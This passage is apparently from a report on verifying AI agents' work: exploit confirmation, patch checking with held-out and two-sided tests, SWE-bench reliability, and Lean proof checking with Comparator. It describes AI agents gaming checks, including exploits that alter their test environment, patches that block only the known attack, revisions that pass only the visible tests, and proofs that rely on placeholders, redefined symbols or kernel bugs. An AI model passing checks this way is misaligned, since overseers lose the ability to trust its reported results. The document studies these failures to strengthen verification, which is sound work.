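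### When the effect is real but the exploit isn't

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) measures how often a check like this accepts bad exploits. Their system looks for flaws in packages, which are reusable JavaScript code that developers build into their own programs. An agent writes an exploit, and an automated check looks for a side effect, such as the contents of a planted file. Ni and colleagues then examined by hand the exploits that passed.

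| Packages tested | Number | Exploit passed the check | Valid on manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks, all known to be vulnerable | 517 | 490 | 433 (88% of those that passed) |
| Recently released, not known to be vulnerable | 260 | 84 | 36 (43% of those that passed) |

One type of flaw lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder. In the recent packages, 37 exploits for this type passed the check, but only 6 were valid. The base-rate formula in the first section would predict the drop between the two rows, since far fewer of the recent packages are likely to have had a flaw to find. But even in the benchmark packages, which all had a real vulnerability, 57 exploits had the right effect for the wrong reason.

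Ni and colleagues sorted 69 invalid exploits, from the benchmarks and a private set of packages with known weaknesses, by why they were invalid. In 34 of them, the exploit was supposed to trick the package into altering a basic object that the rest of the program relies on, but it passed that object to the package directly, which an attacker normally couldn't do. In 20, the agent had replaced built-in functions or otherwise imitated a missing part of the environment, which in effect added the flaw. Another 11 bypassed the package's public functions and ran internal code, tests or examples that an attacker couldn't call.

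These failures happened because the agent's script loaded the package and ran in the same environment, which let the agent change the conditions of the check. In Ulysses, the agent can only send requests to a target on another machine, as a real attacker would, and can't redefine the target's functions. The manual review was deliberately strict, however, and Ni and colleagues think it probably rejected some real vulnerabilities.

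Even with a separate machine, the check doesn't establish which flaw caused the effect. Suppose an agent reports that a download page leaks private files, but it obtained the planted secret through a different flaw on the login page. The system is vulnerable, but the report would send the maintainers to the wrong code. Oke and colleagues call their checker "mechanism blind" for this reason. When they test for a particular flaw, they also require the request that triggered the effect to match that flaw's page, type of input and login requirements. They drop this condition when the agent isn't looking for a particular flaw, because any genuine exploit is then a discovery.

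Removing the suspected cause is another way to check whether it produced the effect. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires an exploit to work on the vulnerable version of a program and fail on the patched one. If it works on both, the patched flaw probably wasn't responsible. This test needs a patch, which newly discovered flaws don't have, and a patch that changes other things can make an exploit fail for unrelated reasons. The next section uses the same comparison to test whether a patch works.

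### Human reproduction at a larger scale

People can reproduce many kinds of flaw that no automated check covers, and judge how serious they are. The largest published figures on this kind of human review come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the findings in open-source projects. A reviewer first reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity, then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers.

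Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the model had produced 6,202 findings in open-source code that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

A month before these figures came out, Bruce Schneier and David Lie criticised Anthropic for not publishing the false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie objected that nobody could tell whether the reported successes were representative without the overall false-alarm rate.

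On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and found 6,009 of those (94.2%) to be valid. The firms prioritized the findings that looked most severe, so the other 31,590 candidates could contain a much larger share of false alarms. Reviewing a random sample of those would give a better estimate of that share.

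The dashboard's rate of valid findings includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic warns that the rate is only one proxy for impact and calls the number of patches more reliable, although patches take time. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings by then.

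The same programme's counts of duplicate and withdrawn findings make the number of distinct new vulnerabilities look smaller, but they don't show that the reviewers accepted false claims. Critics have used these counts to question the programme's validity rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates and 419 that it had withdrawn. A duplicate can be a real bug that the model found twice, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some withdrawals only reflect an edit to an entry.

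The evidence on severity is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings with severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Having people reproduce findings is also slow, and Anthropic describes it as the step that limits how fast it can report them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The maintainers then have to confirm those findings themselves, as curl's maintainers did with reports to its bug bounty.

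### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

curl's experience shows how much a verdict can change when the maintainers make it. In May 2026, an analysis with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, Stenberg and the security team agreed with one, which they rated as low in severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The model had checked each finding again in the source code before calling it confirmed, but neither the code nor a second reading of it could settle what the maintainers had promised their users.

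Working demonstrations helped, but they left the same question open. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with files for reproducing the problem, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

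Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, a rate close to the outside firms' validity rates, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These results come from one unusually well-tested program, and the service had rated all but one of the findings as low in severity. Stenberg notes that curl had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. AI-assisted reports can do much better. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools on the same code for about a year, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) attributes this success to accurate findings backed by a skilled team.

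Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability often depends on whether an attacker can reach it. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company checks this separately when it scans its own code. One group of agents looks for bugs and tries to trigger them in a test environment, and another agent tries to disprove each finding. When a confirmed bug is in shared code, more agents trace whether input from outside the system can reach it in each program that uses that code. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage. However, the tracing agents reach their conclusions by reading code, so those conclusions are a model's judgement and not an observed effect.

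Planted secrets have a similar problem on the home storage devices from the first section, because the checker can't detect that the owner meant the files to be readable.

### Flaws without a clear effect to observe

Some attacks succeed without causing a crash or an error message, so a check that relies on those signs would miss them. Liu and colleagues point out that a database attack can leak data while the website returns normal responses, and that a bypassed login can look like an ordinary one. Ulysses can detect both because its checker looks for specific database rows and login keys. It has no test for attacks that overload a server or for cross-site scripting, whose effect appears in the visitor's browser and not on the server. XBOW's browser check covers cross-site scripting because it observes from the visitor's side.

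Business-logic flaws are even harder to confirm, because the attacker uses working features in a way that breaks the owner's rules. For example, a customer might apply a single-use discount twice. The server processes both orders normally, and an observer who sees the lower price can't tell that anything is wrong without knowing the rule. Planted secrets help only when the flaw exposes private information, as it did in Redmine, and the discount flaw exposes none.

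XBOW now uses a less strict check for some flaws that no planted secret could confirm. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, explains that most of the company's checks still follow fixed rules, but that it compares complex business-logic findings with a generated threat model, which describes what an attacker might try to do to the application. If the threat model misstates the owner's rules, the checker can accept a legitimate action as an exploit or reject a real flaw, even when it has observed exactly what happened.

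## Checking that a bug is fixed

A claim that a bug is gone is hard to confirm because it covers every input anyone might try. A fix also implies that the rest of the program still works. Even people who know the code well sometimes get either claim wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites research in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% of the patches didn't fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one.

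An observer can still gather good evidence for a fix. Its quality depends mainly on which tests the observer runs and whether the agent saw them while it worked.

### The two-sided test

An exploit may stop working after a patch because the patch fixed the flaw, because the test server crashed, or because a setting the exploit needs changed. A two-sided test rules out many of the explanations that don't involve the patch. The observer runs the exploit on the old code and sees it work, applies the patch and sees the exploit fail, then removes the patch and sees the exploit work again. If the exploit still fails at the last step, something other than the patch probably stopped it.

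*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for known kinds of flaw, writes exploits and proposes patches, with this test built in. The system patched 23 flaws for which it had working exploits, and all 23 patches passed. Although the test is well designed, the agent itself ran the tests and transcribed the output, and the researchers didn't rerun them, so the 23 passes are self-reported.

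The sample was also narrow. Eleven of the flaws were in OpenAI's Python library, and the rest were in two practice programs. The paper's table of scan results lists no working exploits for that library, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 flaws. The figures may come from separate runs, but an independent replay would have resolved the discrepancy.

Testing the exploit with and without the patch can't reveal damage that the patch does. If a patch stops the program from compiling or deletes the vulnerable feature, the exploit fails with the patch and works without it, so the patch passes the test. The observer therefore also has to confirm that the patched program builds and still works. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes four checks by the question each one answers. The last column of the table adds an example of a bad patch that would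 pass.

| Check | Question it answers | A bad patch that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the program still compile? | One that leaves the flaw untouched |
| Original exploit | Does the known attack still work? | One that blocks only that attack |
| Existing tests | Do features that already had tests still work? | One that breaks an untested feature |
| Developer's new tests | Does the patch behave as the developer intended on inputs close to the bug? | One that fails on inputs the developer didn't think of |

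The same comparison can use a trusted fix to test an exploit, as in the work of Liu and colleagues in the previous section. In *PoCo*, Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues (2026) had agents write exploits for 23 flaws that auditors had found in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They tried each flaw with three models, and in 50 of the 69 attempts the exploit ran and passed its own checks. The researchers then ran those 50 against the developers' patched code, where a genuine exploit should fail, and judged only 32 to be correct.

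### The gap in the plexus-utils fix

plexus-utils is a library that many Java programs use for routine jobs such as unpacking archives. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, use its history to show how a fix can pass every obvious check and still leave the flaw open.

1. A program asks the library to unpack an archive into the folder `/tmp/x/target`. The archive contains an entry named `../escape.txt`, in which the two dots mean "go up one folder". The original code wrote this file to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, outside the intended folder. An attacker who supplied the archive could therefore write files where they didn't belong.
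2. In 2016 the developers added a check. The library now worked out the full path of each entry and refused to write it unless the path began with `/tmp/x/target`. This blocked the reported attack.
3. An entry named `../target_EVIL/f` leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. That path begins with the same characters as the permitted one, so the library wrote the file, even though `target_EVIL` is a separate folder next to `target`.
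4. In 2025 the developers changed the check to compare against `/tmp/x/target/`, with a slash at the end. The path to the sibling folder doesn't begin that way, so the library refuses it.

The gap had lasted about nine and a half years. It has a separate CVE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026). Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-67030* (2026).

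Replaying the original exploit could not have revealed the gap, because the path `/tmp/x/escape.txt` doesn't begin with `/tmp/x/target`, so the 2016 check rejected it. Attacks with more `../` segments would have failed too, because they lead to folders higher up. The fix would also have passed a two-sided test, since removing the check would have let the original attack through again. To find the gap, someone had to read the new check and design an attack that it would accept.

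### Attacking the patch

P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues published in October 2026, automates that search. It starts from a description of a known flaw, without the official fix or any published exploit. One agent, the exploiter, writes an exploit, and another, the patcher, changes the program until the exploit fails. The exploiter then studies the patched program and looks for another way to exploit the same flaw. If it succeeds, the patcher must block the new exploit as well as the earlier ones. This continues for up to four rounds.

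A separate program, rather than either agent, runs each exploit and decides whether it worked, giving a three-valued verdict like those in the first section. A timeout or a failed build counts as undecided, so a patch that breaks the product gets no credit for stopping the attack. The separate program also restores any product code that the exploiter changes and any exploit that the patcher changes. Otherwise the exploiter could create a new flaw to attack, and the patcher could pass by deleting the exploits.

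Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs. In 41 runs (41%), the exploiter found a new bypass after the patch had blocked the first exploit. A system that only replayed the first exploit would have accepted all 41 patches. With three other models, the rate of new bypasses was between 31% and 47%.

It isn't clear how many different flaws these bypasses represent. The separate program confirmed that each bypass worked, but didn't check whether it was a new line of attack or a reworded version of an old one. But the search may also have stopped too soon, since four of the eight runs that reached the fourth round found another bypass there.

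### Why the tests that guide a repair can't also grade it

P2Patch accepts a patch only if it blocks every exploit collected during the repair. The share of accepted patches that block those exploits is therefore 100% by construction, like the precision figure for Ulysses in the previous section. The 100% doesn't measure whether the patches would stop other attacks.

Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore graded the patches with exploits that they wrote by hand and withheld from the agents until the repair was over. The official fixes block 324 of these exploits, which cover all 101 vulnerabilities. Another 66, which cover 40 of the vulnerabilities, still work after the official fix. The table shows the average share of these exploits that the patches blocked, counting a vulnerability with no accepted patch as zero.

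| How the agent made the patch | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One pass from the description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a working exploit to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With repeated attacks on the patch as well | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patch. The gain from the first exploit alone was small enough to be due to chance. The full process did not change the first score for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, and it cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single pass.

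The held-out tests also show that the checks used during repair overstated success. Of the 101 patches P2Patch attempted, 98 passed all its checks and a review by two people. Only 76 of those blocked every held-out attack that the official fix blocks, and the other 22 missed at least one. An older system, LoopRepair, checks its patches against a single crashing input. By that standard it repaired 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, but on the 39 that the researchers could measure, only 10 of its patches blocked all the held-out attacks that the official fix blocks.

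A test is less useful for grading an agent's work once the agent has used it to revise that work. The agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the bug or by handling only the case the test covers, and the test result is the same either way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this on 449 ordinary bugs. Models wrote patches, then revised them using tests generated by another tool. The revised patches were then graded on the benchmark's held-out tests.

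| | Before revision | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: passed the visible tests | 229 | 251 | +22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: also passed the held-out tests | 179 | 187 | +8 |
| GPT-4o: passed the visible tests | 176 | 198 | +22 |
| GPT-4o: also passed the held-out tests | 118 | 127 | +9 |

Using the visible tests to guide revision helped, but for both models, most of the extra passes came from patches that didn't fix the bug. A later section covers what happens when training rewards agents for passing tests they can see.

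A hidden test can still be incomplete. People wrote the held-out exploits for P2Patch and may have missed whole lines of attack, and the models may have seen some official fixes in their training data. The official fixes are also imperfect. Iranmanesh and colleagues traced 14 gaps in them, including the one in plexus-utils, that developers later closed, typically after about two years. Another nine were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. They would have missed all of these gaps if they had assumed that the official fixes were correct.

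### Patches that only stop the crash

Many evaluations of security patches rerun the original exploit and then run functional tests. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, lists this combination among the common ways to validate a patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this method overstates how many repairs are correct.

A program often crashes far from the mistake that caused the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler packed the arguments of some function calls incorrectly, which later made another part of the program read memory it shouldn't. The developers corrected the compiler, but an agent instead added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped the exploit, but the compiler still silently produced faulty code for inputs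 that had never caused a crash.

Shen and colleagues also looked at 92 tasks in which the developers had fixed code outside the functions named in the crash report. In these tasks, 64% of the agents' patches changed functions named in the report and still stopped the exploit. A patch in a different place from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, but this suggests that many agents treated the symptom rather than the cause. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of *PatchBench* (2026), testing patches against the exploit alone gave agents a success rate 1.83 times as high, on average, as the full set of checks did.

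More automated tests don't always expose differences between repair agents. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. They replayed the original exploits, ran the projects' tests, and replayed variants of the exploits made with a fuzzer, a program that generates many altered inputs. None of the three checks showed a statistically clear difference between the agents.

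Security experts who didn't know which agent wrote which patch then compared the patches for 144 bugs that both agents appeared to have fixed. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs (47%) and Codex's for 39 (27%), and judged the rest equivalent. They also found that more of Kumushi's patches addressed the root cause.

A replay shows what happens on the inputs someone tried, but an expert who understands the code can also reason about inputs nobody ran. The experts could be wrong, since there was no answer key giving the true root cause of each bug. Their analysis is best used to suggest a new attack, which an observer can then run.

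### Ordinary bugs and unclear requirements

Most bugs aren't security flaws and have no exploit to replay, so checkers rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from the first section, contains 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. Graders then run held-out tests based on the developers' fix to check the agent's patch.

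*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and running all of them showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. The researchers then used a tool, PatchDiff, to generate inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. It found such inputs for 260 patches (29.6%), most of which had passed all the existing tests.

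A difference from the developers' fix isn't always an error, because a bug report may leave some behaviour open. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Since two thirds of the sample remained undecided, the 29.6% can't serve as an error rate. More testing wouldn't settle the undecided cases, because the observer already knows what the program does and needs someone to decide which behaviour is correct.

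### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers are usually best placed to make that decision. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing maintainers' judgement with SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

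Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%. The models' scores from maintainers were on average about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it.

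Together, those two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. But the adjustment uses only 47 human patches, so by a rough calculation their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so chance in the human sample is unlikely to explain all of it.

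The gap also doesn't measure how often the tests accepted a patch that failed to fix the bug. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other code. Both reasons contradict the claim that the bug is fixed and the program still works. But the maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't follow the project's rules, and those patches may still have fixed the bug.

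The mix of reasons varied between models. Maintainers found more functional problems in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test-passing patches than in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt at each task, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the objections. The maintainers were also reviewing patches for old problems without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68%. The study used only part of one benchmark, one agent harness, and models no newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may differ for current models.

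### When the tests reject a working fix

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. To check this, it had them review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, described in the first section, found many tests that reject working solutions, but it deliberately looked at tasks that models often failed. METR's standard was also higher, since a patch can work and still not be good enough to merge.

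OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Experienced engineers, five for each task under review, counted 249 (34.1%). The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Other tests were too strict and required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature.

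These faults also make high scores harder to interpret. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to detect. Others may be correct fixes that happened to match an unstated requirement, or that a model reproduced from its training data.

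Stricter tests accept fewer wrong patches but can reject more correct ones. In a project called SWE-ABS, Wu, Feng and colleagues added tests to SWE-bench Verified. They found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests depended on behaviour specific to the official fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The stricter tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Many of the rejected patches were probably wrong, but we can't tell from the count alone how many were valid alternatives to the official fix.

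Sometimes the tests are sound but the software that runs them is faulty. Wu, Feng and colleagues also describe an audit in which correcting the program that reads the test results changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. In an older study of automated repair, the patched program was the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and the test setup used it to help judge the results, so a faulty patch could have affected its own grade.

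*Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to look for faults like these in published results, without running any new tests. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, apart from comments and spacing. Such a copy should pass if the fix lies entirely within the code the model rewrote, so the share of these copies recorded as failing estimates how often the setup rejects correct patches. However, this method can't detect a test that is too closely tied to the developer's fix, because an exact copy of that fix will pass.

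## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

A formal mathematical proof contains every step of its argument, so a machine can check them all, whereas a test suite tries only some of the inputs a program might receive. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom, meaning a statement accepted without proof, or follows from earlier ones. If the list already contains "A" and "A implies B", then "B" may come next.

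Ordinary mathematical papers leave out most of these steps and rely on readers to fill them in. Writing them out used to take a lot of work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI now does this much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, which is too long for anyone to read, but a program can check it.

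A good proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so people can trust its verdict even if agents submit thousands of bad proofs for each good one. But it only checks whether the formal theorem is proved. People usually also want to know whether that theorem is the one they had in mind and whether the proof written in ordinary language is sound, and these questions need separate checks.

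### Statements, axioms and placeholders

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. The user writes the theorem in Lean's language (the *formal statement*) and then gives commands for building a proof. Lean turns the commands into basic logical steps, and a small program called the *proof kernel* checks each step. The rest of Lean is large and has bugs, but if a bug there produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

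Proofs can also cite results that someone has already formalised. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, by Hales's count.

Most Lean proofs rest on three standard axioms. Users can add their own, so an agent could "prove" a theorem by declaring it to be an axiom. Users can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof they haven't finished. Lean then treats the unproved statement as if it were an axiom, which lets people work on the rest of a long argument first.

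*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's manual, describes increasingly strict checks and classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. A successful build shows that the kernel accepted the theorem, but an earlier result the theorem relies on may still contain a placeholder. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on reveals such placeholders. Running the stored proof through the kernel again catches code that added a theorem without a kernel check.

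All of these checks can miss a change in what the statement means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a two-line file that appears to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, so the theorem is true because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean displays the theorem with an ordinary plus sign, and the build, the axiom list and the repeated kernel check all pass. Rute argued that Lean needed a tool that compares the proved theorem with a reference copy written by someone else.

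### How Comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built one such tool, *Comparator*, for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Comparator takes two files. A trusted party writes the *challenge*, which contains the formal statement with a placeholder where the proof should go. The agent supplies the *solution*, which contains the same statement with a proof.

1. Comparator builds the challenge and exports the result to a format that lists its statements and definitions.
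2. It builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the solution's code can change. This is necessary because building a Lean file can run any code the file contains, including code that tampers with the challenge or with Lean itself.
3. It exports the solution, also in a sandbox. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files because someone could craft one to attack the program that reads it.
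4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must match the one in the challenge, and so must every definition that the statement uses. In Rute's example the text of the statement would match, but the plus sign would refer to a different definition, so the solution would fail.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the trusted party allowed. A proof with a placeholder fails here.
6. It replays the whole proof in the kernel, outside the sandbox and out of reach of the solution's code.

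The agent therefore controls only the proof. The trusted party controls the statement, the list of axioms and the kernel. A pass still depends on several assumptions, which the documentation for Comparator and Lean's manual set out:

- The challenge states the right theorem, and the libraries it imports are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine, which could have let it alter the challenge.
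- The sandbox works, and nobody runs Comparator from an account with special privileges. The recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the current sandbox.
- Comparator, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.
- The kernel is correct. If the user turns on a second kernel, only one of the two has to be.
- Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate a version of this logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore be a contradiction in the set theory too.

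Comparator alone can't verify the answer to a challenge that leaves part of the statement for the agent to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks the agent to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to what it filled in. The agent could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial and passes every check, but it doesn't answer the question. According to the documentation, someone or something else must always check such answers.

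### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The assumption that the kernel is correct failed in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add one when it's odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" with no placeholders. It passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

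de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Lean lets users define new types of object, and one type can be nested inside another. When the kernel processed certain nested types, it made a simplified copy that left out parts the copy didn't need, and it never checked those parts. An invalid expression placed there could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as disproved it.

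nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated bug, which was that it failed to verify a type's name in one kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that this version would accept in exactly the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. The nanoda bug had been public and fixed for about a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

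Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour. Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found then because models had become good enough to find them.

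The episode is evidence for using two kernels, provided both are up to date, because a false proof had to exploit a different mistake in each. Afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to help look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda would have caught all of them.

However, you can't estimate the risk by multiplying the two kernels' small failure rates, because the failures aren't random. An agent can keep revising a false proof until it passes both kernels. Kernels can also share bugs because one reuses another's code or design. lean4lean, another alternative kernel, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of these types was adapted from the official one.

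By November, Lean came with a command that checks a proof in six ways. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026), a page on a website written by AI agents, lists them. Two use Lean's own kernel, and the other four use lean4lean, nanoda, a kernel called con-leche and a translation of con-leche into another language. The six checks are not fully independent, because two share a kernel and another two share a design. con-leche also provides a different kind of assurance, a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

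### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Extra kernels don't help if the formal statement is wrong. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (December 2026) altered it in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* to show how a misleading version could pass.

The intended statement was that for every even number n from 6 upwards, there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. The altered version instead required that (p + q) − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The altered statement therefore requires only that p + q be no greater than n.

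The primes 3 and 3 always satisfy this condition. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true. When Karazoupis tested the pair with ordinary arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, its sum equaled the number only for 6.

This was a planned demonstration with a one-line change, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident. Lean's documentation covers this rule for subtraction, and an experienced user would have a good chance of spotting the problem. Someone who didn't know the rule could still catch it by checking which primes the proof gives for 20.

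Lean has other defaults that can change a statement's meaning. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, and then does algebra with 1/(n + 1). If the equation always has a solution, there is no such n and the passage is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function treats n as 0, and Lean accepts the algebra.

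Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether n exists. This rules out an AI translator that correctly handles every possible text, but not one that requires a proof that n exists before translating. That translator would reject some sound passages, but this default couldn't mislead it.

### Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), proposed four questions to ask before treating such code as evidence for a paper:

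1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Comparator can handle much of the last three, especially with a second kernel. Matching the statements requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

Buzzard illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. A Lean statement about all natural numbers looks right, but it includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would be noticed. The change to Goldbach's conjecture was more dangerous because it made the statement easier to prove.

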